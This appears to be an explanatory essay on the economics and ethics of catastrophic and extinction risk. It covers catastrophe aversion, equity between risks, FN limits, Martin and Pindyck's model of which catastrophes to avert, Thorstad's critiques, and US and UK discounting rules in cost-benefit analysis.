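The last aim looks absurd here, because Gus avoids uncertainty only in the sense that he is certain to die. Bovens gives a case where the same ranking is reasonable. If base-jumping and urban cycling kill equal numbers of people, a government may protect the cyclists first, even though the base-jumping deaths are concentrated among a few daredevils. But the reason seems to be that the jumpers chose a higher risk, not that uncertainty is bad for the cyclists.

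Whether a shared fate is better or worse often depends on what else people would lose. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the President and Vice President of the United States don't travel together, so that one will survive to govern. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1968 imagined a family of four choosing seats on four aircraft, one of them defective. Schelling thought the family should fly together. Each member's risk is the same either way, but if they fly together there is almost no chance that some will be left to mourn the others.

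### Equal risks lead to more spread

The lottery gives Gus and Hana equal prospects and ensures that they don't both die, so the government can achieve both aims if it can arrange for exactly one person to die. It rarely can, because when a policy spreads a risk over more people, each of them usually lives or dies independently of the others.

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that equal prospects and catastrophe aversion then conflict. Start with the named victim, where the two risks are 1 and 0, and replace them with independent risks of 0.5 each:

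| Number of deaths | Risks of 1 and 0 | Independent risks of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |

The average is still one death, but the distribution is now a mean-preserving spread. If society counts only deaths, and u(n) is the utility of n deaths, it prefers the equal risks only if

0.25 × u(0) + 0.5 × u(1) + 0.25 × u(2) > u(1)

Subtracting 0.5 × u(1) from both sides and doubling gives

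0.5 × u(0) + 0.5 × u(2) > u(1)

Society would therefore rather toss a coin between no deaths and two deaths than accept one certain death. This preference is risk-seeking about deaths, the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

The same thing happens with smaller risks and larger groups. Take any two people with unequal independent risks, and let d be half the difference. Giving both of them the average risk raises the chance that both die by d², raises the chance that neither dies by d², and lowers the chance of exactly one death by 2d². With risks of 30% and 10%, for example, the chance of two deaths rises from 3% to 4% and the chance of none from 63% to 64%. If k other people are certain to die, expected utility changes by

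d² × [u(k) + u(k + 2) − 2 × u(k + 1)]

If a society always prefers more equal risks, this must be positive for every k, so the society must be risk-seeking at every number of deaths.

The proof assumes that only deaths count. A society could value fairness separately, as in a later model by Keeney and Robert Winkler. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) includes the equity of the process and the equity of the eventual deaths alongside the loss of life.

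The conflict is also small when the group is large and the risks really are independent. Let the social cost of an event be the square of the number of deaths, which is strong catastrophe aversion, and consider a city of a million people with an average of 1,000 deaths:

| Distribution of deaths | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths for certain | 1,000,000 |
| An independent one in 1,000 risk for each person | 1,000,999 |
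| A one in 1,000 chance that everyone dies | 1,000,000,000 |

Spreading the risk evenly adds only 0.1% to the cost. A catastrophe-averse city could easily accept that for the sake of fairness, and would object only to the last policy, in which the deaths happen together.

### Prospects first or outcomes first

An *ex ante* evaluation starts from each person's prospects, and an *ex post* evaluation starts from the possible outcomes. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that connects the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem derives a form of utilitarianism from essentially three premises: expected utility theory, impartiality, and the ex ante Pareto principle, under which an option is better if it is better for each person given the uncertainty.

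A short version of the argument covers Gus and Hana, if we add that society is indifferent whenever everyone is:

1. Gus and Hana each have a 50% chance of dying under both the shared fate and the lottery. Neither of them has a reason to prefer one policy, so society must be indifferent too.
2. Impartiality makes Gus's death exactly as bad as Hana's. The lottery is an even chance of one or the other, so by expected utility theory it is exactly as bad as Gus's death for certain.

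All three policies therefore tie, as utilitarianism implies, and society can't prefer a policy because it avoids catastrophe or promotes either kind of equality. The theorem applies only to a fixed population, so it doesn't rank policies that affect who will exist.

Diamond rejected the second step. Only the lottery gives Gus a chance of survival, which seems a good reason to prefer it even though exactly one person dies either way. One way to account for this is to take the square root of each person's expected utility before adding. If living is worth 1 and dying 0, the lottery scores 2 × √0.5 = 1.41 and naming Gus to die scores 1.

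Preferring the lottery can violate dominance. If naming Gus to die also raised Hana's utility from 1 to 1.2, that option would score √1.2 = 1.10, still less than the lottery. Yet however the coin lands, naming Gus leaves one person dead and a survivor who is better off than the lottery's survivor. Also, if the coin toss selects Gus, the same reasoning supports tossing again, unless society takes into account the chance he has already had.

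The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed an ex post criterion in 2010. For each outcome, it finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, then averages those levels over the possible outcomes. With a square-root function, one survivor and one death are as good as a welfare of ((√1 + √0) / 2)² = 0.25 for both people. The lottery and the named victim are each worth 0.25, while the shared fate is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the criterion favours concentrating the deaths.

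Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed an ex post function in 2008 that can do the opposite. It averages this quantity over the possible outcomes:

[1 − (1 − ε × u₁) × (1 − ε × u₂) × …] / ε

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the people's utilities, and a positive ε makes the function catastrophe-averse. The table compares these rules. Its last column shows how likely it would have to be that both people survive before each rule ranked a shared fate as highly as the lottery:

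| Rule | Shared fate | Lottery | Named victim | Chance of joint survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ex ante, square root | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 50% |
| Fleurbaey, square root | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Bommier and Zuber, ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 67% |

Both ex post rules sometimes override what everyone wants. If the chance of joint survival were 40%, Fleurbaey's criterion would still favour the shared fate, although Gus and Hana would each prefer the lottery's 50% chance of survival and the shared fate would cause an average of 1.2 deaths instead of 1. If the chance were 60%, Bommier and Zuber's function would favour the lottery, although both people would prefer the shared fate, which would cause fewer deaths on average. This can happen even if Gus and Hana agree about everything, whereas Blessenohl's cases involve people with different attitudes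 to risk.

Defenders of ex post evaluation can reply that Gus and Hana prefer the lottery only because neither knows who will lose. The government knows that somebody will, and that the loser would have preferred the other policy. This is a reasonable defence of caring about inequality, but it is harder to accept when the policy kills more people on average. Both ex post rules also rank the lottery and naming Gus equally, so they don't account for the unfairness that troubled Diamond.

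Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, found more ways to satisfy ex ante and ex post aims together when the only possible outcomes are life and death than when welfare can take any value.

### What people choose

In Rheinberger and Treich's review, 13 of the 19 tabulated results show a preference for concentrated deaths, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. Regulators often assume instead that the public is catastrophe-averse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept a much greater social impact from many small accidents than from rarer, more severe ones.

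In one study, researchers asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. In another study, several hundred students chose between making single-death accidents less frequent and making accidents with 300 deaths less frequent. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though targeting the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

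Some of this evidence concerns fairness more than catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one respondent chose equal doses, almost certainly because they wanted to treat the islanders alike. Rheinberger and Treich count this choice as acceptance of catastrophe, because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths under equal doses and 2.96 when the northerners get all the serum.

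Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) put Keeney's comparison directly to 118 people. The choice was between sacrificing one unidentified person in a group of 100 and exposing everyone in the group to an independent 1% risk of death, which would carry a 26% chance of killing two or more. One hundred respondents approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

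Wording also matters a great deal. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose a sure result over a gamble when the options described lives saved, but only 22% did when the same options described deaths. The type of hazard may matter too, since one study found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents and another found catastrophe acceptance for road accidents. In the road study, social cost rose with the number of deaths to the power of 0.84, so an accident with 100 deaths counted as much as about 48 accidents with one death each. Some respondents explained that a planner is to blame for many small accidents, while a rare large one is bad luck.

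All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so they say little about attitudes to extinction.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that society shouldn't model an accident's impact with any function of the number of deaths, whatever its exponent. An accident is also a signal of future trouble, and one that kills hardly anyone can have immense consequences if it persuades people that a technology is more dangerous than they believed. Slovic and his colleagues recommend modelling those consequences in detail. A planner who counts the later deaths, lost trust and economic damage directly doesn't need catastrophe aversion in many cases where it seems natural.

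### Limits on group risk

Several European countries nevertheless limit large accidents more strictly than small ones. They use FN diagrams, which plot how often accidents with N or more deaths are likely to happen, and draw a line that the frequency should not cross. On logarithmic scales, a line with a slope steeper than −1 is catastrophe-averse.

Dutch limits on accident frequency tighten with the square of the number of deaths. If a hazardous site is allowed an accident with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, it is allowed one with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10 million years. An accident ten times as large must be a hundred times rarer, so it can contribute only a tenth as many expected deaths. No regulator applies such a limit to extinction, but extending it to 8 billion deaths would allow one accident in about 6 × 10²² years. The upper bound on RHIC's strangelet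 risk, based on evidence from exploding stars, is more than 100 trillion times higher than that standard allows.

Rheinberger and Treich say that these limits lack a good theoretical basis. They cite a proof by Evans and Verlander that applying an FN line amounts to a minimax rule, which judges a site only by the point where it comes closest to the line or crosses it furthest. Two invented sites show the problem. All figures are per million years:

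| | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | Expected deaths | Deaths squared, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Site A | 9.9 | 0.099 | 0.00099 | 109 | 2,950 |
| Site B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 11 | 1,100 |

Site A passes and site B fails, although A has ten times as many expected deaths. Even a regulator who measures harm by the square of the number of deaths should prefer B.

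### When the disaster kills everyone

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared two wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. As *High risk, low reward* recounts, Parfit thought the second would be many times worse than the first. (Researchers have since put versions of the comparison to the public.)

Catastrophe aversion can't explain that judgment. If the badness of a war rises with the square of the number of deaths, killing everyone is only 2% worse than killing 99%. For the last 1% of deaths to matter more than all the others together, the badness would have to rise with the 69th power of the number of deaths. Parfit's reason is that humanity can recover if anyone survives, whereas extinction means the loss of all later lives, art and science. Extinction is more like the loss of both President and Vice President than like the family's plane crash, because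 although it leaves nobody to mourn, it also leaves nobody to carry on.

How much worse the second war is depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. *High risk, low reward* presents a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. The expected future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. If the lives of people now living count as one century of value and survivors would recover fully, the last 1% of deaths would be about three times as bad as the first 99% at the higher risk, and about 1,000 times as bad at the lower risk.

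These future losses also matter when we value equality of outcomes. Rheinberger and Treich note that outcomes are most equal when either nobody or everybody dies. If we consider only people now alive, Fleurbaey's criterion with a square root values the certain death of 1% of humanity at 0.99² = 0.9801 and a 1% chance that everyone dies at 0.99, so it favours risking extinction. But the gamble also puts the future at risk. If we add the future's value separately, a future worth as much as the present generation is enough to reverse the ranking.

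Bommier and Zuber introduced their function in a paper on a related question, whether a society that treats generations equally can still discount the future. The answer turns out to be yes if it is catastrophe-averse. Let every generation that exists have a utility of u, and let the chance that humanity ends after each generation be h. Their function, applied to generations instead of individuals, then gives the same total as adding up the generations' utilities and multiplying each one by

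D = (1 − h) × (1 − ε × u)

once for every generation that comes before it. A utilitarian would discount only by the risk of extinction, 1 − h. The second factor comes from catastrophe aversion. A distant generation exists only if many others have existed before it, so any benefit to that generation adds to a history that has already gone well, where a catastrophe-averse planner gives additions less weight.

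If h is 0.1% and ε × u is 1%, the planner discounts by 1.1% per generation:

| | Utilitarian | Catastrophe-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Value of humanity's survival, in units of u | 1,000 | 91 |
| Weight of a small benefit to the present generation | 1 | 0.091 |
| Weight of the same benefit to the hundredth generation | 0.91 | 0.030 |

Catastrophe aversion reduces the value placed on survival and the weight of present benefits by the same factor, so a catastrophe-averse planner and a utilitarian one would give up the same present benefits to reduce the chance of immediate extinction. They disagree about the hundredth generation, whose benefits count for 91% as much as present ones to the utilitarian and only about a third as much to the catastrophe-averse planner. The two factors are exactly equal only when the risk of extinction is constant over time.

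## Several possible catastrophes: which to avert

A government facing pandemics, climate change, terrorism and floods has to decide which are worth paying to prevent. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that it can choose wrongly if it assesses each danger separately and averts those for which the benefit exceeds the cost, even when the catastrophes are independent of one another.

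In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later, and each will halve consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, now and later. The utility of consuming C is −1/C, a concave function.

| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

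The best policy is to avert only one of the two catastrophes, even though each project is worthwhile when judged alone. While both threaten, society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either one. Once people have escaped one halving they are richer, so they would lose less utility from the other and would give up at most 33% to avert it.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

In the full model, consumption per person grows steadily until a catastrophe strikes. Each type of catastrophe arrives at random, at a fixed average rate, and permanently destroys a random share of consumption. It can strike more than once. Three numbers describe the choice:

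- τ is the share of consumption that society must give up for ever to avert a catastrophe.
- w is society's willingness to pay, the largest share it would give up for ever to avert that catastrophe while all the others still threaten.
- η is the curvature of the utility function, which Jones calls γ. Martin and Pindyck mostly assume that it is above 1. When it is 2, utility is −1/C, as in the example.

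A separate test would avert every catastrophe whose w exceeds its τ. To find the best combination, Martin and Pindyck first convert the benefits and costs into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score, where

score = (1 + the sum of their Bs) / (the product of their (1 + K)s)

Averting nothing scores 1.

When η is 2, expected welfare is −1/D, where D is the growth rate plus the rate at which society discounts future utility, minus a separate amount for each type of catastrophe. The benefits add because averting a catastrophe restores its amount to D, whatever else society averts. B is the resulting proportional increase in D. The costs multiply because each payment takes a share of the consumption that the other payments leave.

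Suppose η is 2 and society faces a plague and a flood. Averting the plague is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%, so its B is 1.5 and its K is 0.25. Averting the flood is worth 10% and costs 5%, so its B is 0.111 and its K is 0.053.

| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 1 |
| Avert the flood | 1.111 / 1.053 | 1.06 |
| Avert the plague | 2.5 / 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Avert both | 2.611 / (1.25 × 1.053) | 1.98 |

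With this curvature, a score of 2 is as good as doubling everyone's consumption forever. Each project is worth more than it costs when considered alone, yet society does best by averting only the plague. Averting the flood costs 5% of consumption. It is worth 10% while the plague still threatens, but only 4.3% once the plague has been averted.

Choosing projects one at a time, starting with the best, doesn't solve the problem. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, also with η at 2, averting catastrophe X is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting Y or Z is worth 37.5% and costs 20%:

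| Averted | Score |
|---|---|
| X | 1.33 |
| Y | 1.28 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |

X is the best single choice, but the best combination leaves it out. In general, society has to compare every possible set.

Testing each catastrophe separately does work if utility is logarithmic (η = 1). As η rises, society should often avert fewer catastrophes. Suppose it faces many small ones, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. It should avert 17 of them when η is 2, nine when η is 3 and six when η is 4. If every w and τ stays fixed, only one catastrophe is worth averting once η is high enough. Greater risk aversion can therefore lead to fewer precautions, although it also tends to raise willingness to pay for protection against the worst losses.

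### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, assuming growth of 2% a year and a 2% discount rate on future utility. The average loss from a pandemic or a nuclear attack includes deaths, which they convert into an equivalent loss of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Average interval | Average loss | Cost, τ | w if η = 2 | w if η = 4 | Worth averting if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
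| Pandemic | 50 years | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | η = 2 or 4 |
| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | η = 4 only |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | η = 2 or 4 |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | η = 2 only |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | η = 2 or 4 |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | η = 2 only |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | Neither |

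Each of the seven catastrophes is worth averting when considered alone, at both levels of curvature, but society should avert only five of them if η is 2 and four if η is 4. Climate catastrophe replaces bioterrorism on the list at the higher value. A climate catastrophe is unlikely but would destroy a large share of consumption, and more curvature gives such large losses much more weight.

Martin and Pindyck call these figures "speculative and largely illustrative". Their rate for nuclear terrorism, for example, is roughly the average of one estimate that implies a 50% chance of an attack in ten years and others that imply 5%. Small changes in the figures can also alter the recommendations. With η at 2, averting a climate catastrophe is not worthwhile at a cost of 4% of consumption, but it would be if the cost were less than about 3.4%.

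Testing each danger separately is a mistake, but it also does fairly little harm here. By the model's scores, when η is 2, averting all seven instead of the best five is as bad as losing 0.9% of consumption. Averting the best five is worth a 28% increase in consumption, so testing them separately still achieves most of the gain. When η is 4, the mistake is as bad as losing about 1.9% of consumption.

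### Catastrophes that kill

Some disasters, such as the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, kill many people but leave the survivors about as rich as before. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extend the model to such events using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. Estimates range from about three to ten times a person's lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck use seven.

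If η is 2 and current consumption is 1, each person's utility is −1. Death lowers that by 7, to −8, which is the utility of consuming one-eighth as much. A death is as bad as an 88% drop in one person's consumption. If a pandemic kills 5% of the population, average utility falls to −1.35, which is as bad as a 26% drop in everyone's consumption.

With η at 3, society would give up about 10% of its consumption to prevent pandemics that occur every 50 years on average and kill about 4% of people. If it could eliminate severe recessions, it would give up only about 6%, so each kind of protection still reduces the value of the other. But the rule that benefits add no longer holds exactly, because the model now divides people into the living and the dead, with different levels of consumption. Society therefore has to calculate welfare separately for each policy.

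The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and it may not apply to disasters that kill a large part of the population. Martin and Pindyck note that applying it to all Americans gives a total of about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. In a revised version, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020), they defend using it, arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying.

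That defence doesn't apply to extinction, where everyone's chance of dying is 100%. With η at 2, the formula implies that everyone dying would be only as bad as everyone's consumption falling to one-eighth of its present level. For the average American that is about $5,000 a year, which many people already live on.

### Escaping every extinction risk

Preventing one cause of extinction makes it more valuable to prevent the others, because humanity survives only if it escapes them all. Preventing one achieves little if another is likely to kill everyone anyway. Catastrophes that destroy consumption interact in the opposite way, since preventing one makes people richer and so less in need of protection from the next.

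Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks of 50% each. Its chance of survival is 25%. Removing one risk raises that to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points, and removing the other raises it to 100%, a gain of 50 points. The chances of survival happen to be the same numbers as later consumption before costs in Martin and Pindyck's simplest example (¼, ½ and 1), so we can compare the two cases directly:

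| | Neither averted | One averted | Both averted | Gain from averting one | Further gain from averting the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, utility −1/C | −4 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Consumption, logarithmic utility | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Survival, expected value | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Survival, REU with R(x) = x² | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Risk aversion strengthens both patterns. The more curved the utility of consumption, the more one precaution reduces the value of the next. Under REU, removing the second of the two extinction risks gains four times as much as removing the first, compared with twice as much under expected value, because a risk-averse chooser gives little weight to survival when it is unlikely.

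Testing each project separately can also lead society to do too little. Suppose that removing each of two risks means giving up a sure benefit worth 0.3 of the future's value. Removing either risk alone gains only 0.25, so each project fails its test. Removing both gains 0.75 and gives up 0.6, which is worthwhile under both expected value and REU.

The effect is large only if the other risks are large. With two risks of 1% each, removing one makes removing the other about 1% more valuable under expected value and 2% more valuable under this version of REU.

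Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much this can matter when risks recur. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, their method gives these costs per year of life saved:

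| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Humanity otherwise survives for the full million years | $0.125 |
| Total extinction risk is 20% per century | $50 |
| The same, but the programme lowers the risk only in this century | $250 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The last correction alone raises the programme's cost per year of life saved from below that figure to above it.

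### Will the danger pass?

The same reasoning applies to risks in different centuries. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a higher risk of extinction often doesn't make reducing that risk more important.

Take again the simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving this century is worth v/r, counting this century as well as later ones, or five centuries if r is 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the probability of extinction by f × r, so it gains

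f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting this century's risk by a given proportion is worth the same however high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. But a cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth half a century if the risk is 2% per century, but only a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%.

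Even on more optimistic assumptions about our influence, reducing the risk is worth little while it stays high. Lowering it from 20% to 18% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If the danger then falls to a low level, surviving the present century could secure a very long future. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth, in centuries, if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

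| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Prevention is extremely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that both will be true. Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would reduce the risk by so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. But the model behind this claim treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people worried about extinction point to new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

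These objections may make a short time of perils unlikely, but even an unlikely one can matter a great deal under expected value. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century, and a 10% chance to a risk that falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries on average, almost all of it from the less likely case. If she uses REU with R(x) = x², the cut is worth only about 1.1 centuries, because this R gives little weight to unlikely good outcomes and her chance of reaching the long, safe future is only 6.4% before the cut.

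## Government cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic and extinction risk

Governments usually evaluate precautions by comparing their costs and benefits in money, and rarely use a model like Martin and Pindyck's. If a project saves lives, officials need a price for a small reduction in the risk of death.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain how American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life, which Martin and Pindyck used to price deaths in a pandemic. Agencies can ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying this year by, say, one in 10,000, or observe how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, $11.8 million, implies that people would each pay $1,180 for a one-in-10,000 reduction. Ten thousand people would then pay $11.8 million in total, and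 on average one fewer of them would die.

An analyst multiplies the value of a statistical life, the price an agency puts on preventing one expected death, by the expected number of lives saved, then discounts later benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. The method is risk-neutral about deaths because only their expected number matters. People's caution about their own safety affects the price, but the agency gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together, whereas the Dutch limits on large accidents do.

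### When the risk is no longer small

The price comes from small risks, and it can't simply be scaled up. Suppose a woman has logarithmic utility and values her life at seven times her lifetime consumption, which is Martin and Pindyck's figure. The table gives amounts as shares of that consumption:

| Her risk of death | Value by the standard method | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
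|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 70% | 50% | 118% |
| 50% | 350% | 97% | 110,000% |
| 100% | 700% | 99.9% | No sum is enough |

For risks up to about 1%, the amount a person would pay to avoid the risk, the compensation she would demand to accept it, and the standard figure are nearly equal. Above that, the amount she would pay falls below the standard figure because she can't pay more than she has, while the compensation she would demand has no upper limit. An analyst then has to decide whether people must buy safety or are entitled to it.

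Compensation matters because economists usually defend cost-benefit analysis on the grounds that a project's winners could compensate its losers and still be better off. If everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or be paid. The government could pay people in advance, but according to the last column, it could afford to do so only while each person's risk is fairly small.

The method also counts only the deaths of people alive when disaster strikes, not the lives that would have followed, so extinction counts as only about 1% worse than a war that kills 99% of humanity. Discounting further reduces the weight given to later disasters. At 3% a year, a death in 100 years counts for about a twentieth of a death today, and at 7% it counts for less than an eight-hundredth.

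### American and British rules

US federal agencies analyse regulations using Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, analysts calculate net benefits at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, and may add a lower rate if a rule has important effects on later generations. If a rule's annual effects reach $1 billion, they must also estimate the probabilities of different results. They report averages and ranges, and the circular sets no general rule for giving the worst cases extra weight.

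According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* (2023), the 2023 revision lowered the main discount rate to 2% and explained when agencies could count effects outside the United States. The rate gradually fell to 1.1% for effects in the distant future. OMB dropped the 7% rate, which agencies had justified partly as an allowance for risk. Analysts could instead account for risk aversion by replacing an uncertain benefit with its certainty equivalent.

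Accounting for risk with certainty equivalents, rather than a higher discount rate, raises the estimated value of disaster prevention. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone's consumption will halve, and that utility is −1/C, where C is consumption, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much after the fall. A stockpile of medicine pays each person $100 if consumption halves and nothing otherwise. A road pays each person about $11 if consumption doesn't halve and nothing if it does. Both pay $10 on average, but the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payment that people would value equally, is $30.80 for the stockpile and $7.70 for the road. A higher discount rate would reduce the value of both, although only the road adds to society's risk.

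In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version, which uses discount rates of 3% and 7%.

British officials use the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to assessing public projects. Until the 2026 reform, its discount rate was

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

Here δ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, μ is the curvature of utility, and L is for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives the example of natural disasters that could disrupt a project but are unconnected to it, and adds a small premium because projects tend to do well when the economy does. The Treasury doesn't claim that all of L is an annual chance of extinction, which would give humanity a 63% chance of dying out within a century.

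HM Treasury explains that a high L is a reason to consume more in the near term, because disaster may strike before later benefits arrive. This makes sense for a project such as a railway, which doesn't affect the danger. But when a programme reduces the danger, a higher estimate of the risk oddly lowers the value of its later benefits.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended a discount rate of 3% for most projects. It kept L at 1% but redefined it as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. It also added a new term of −0.5% for rare economic disasters. The old L raised the discount rate because a disaster might prevent people from enjoying later benefits. The new term lowers the rate because a disaster might leave people poor and in greater need of those benefits, so its negative sign fits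 disasters that leave survivors.

Freeman and Groom recommended setting L to −0.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which gives a total rate of 1.5%. This adjustment has the same purpose as the certainty equivalents in the stockpile example. The chancellor confirmed the 3% headline rate in the autumn Budget. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

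| Rule or proposal | Annual rate | Value today of 1,000 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4, 2003, reinstated in 2025 | 3% and 7% | 412 and 131 |
| Circular A-4, 2023 | 2% | 552 |
| Green Book before the 2026 reform | 3.5% | 356 |
| Green Book, new headline rate | 3% | 412 |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal for social insurance | 1.5% | 640 |

The choice between the review's two discount rates makes more difference the further away a benefit is. Under the review's full schedule, which lowers both rates after 30 years and again after 75, a benefit in 100 years keeps about 34% of its value for a social insurance project and 8% for a standard one. For effects more than about 125 years away, the review recommends analyzing people's welfare directly instead of using a standard discount rate.

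### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley argue that even standard US cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider disasters that kill at least five billion people, and use Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17% in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade is about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

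Their programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation is as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
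2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if only benefits to them are counted. These figures rest on cautious assumptions. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, then with a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

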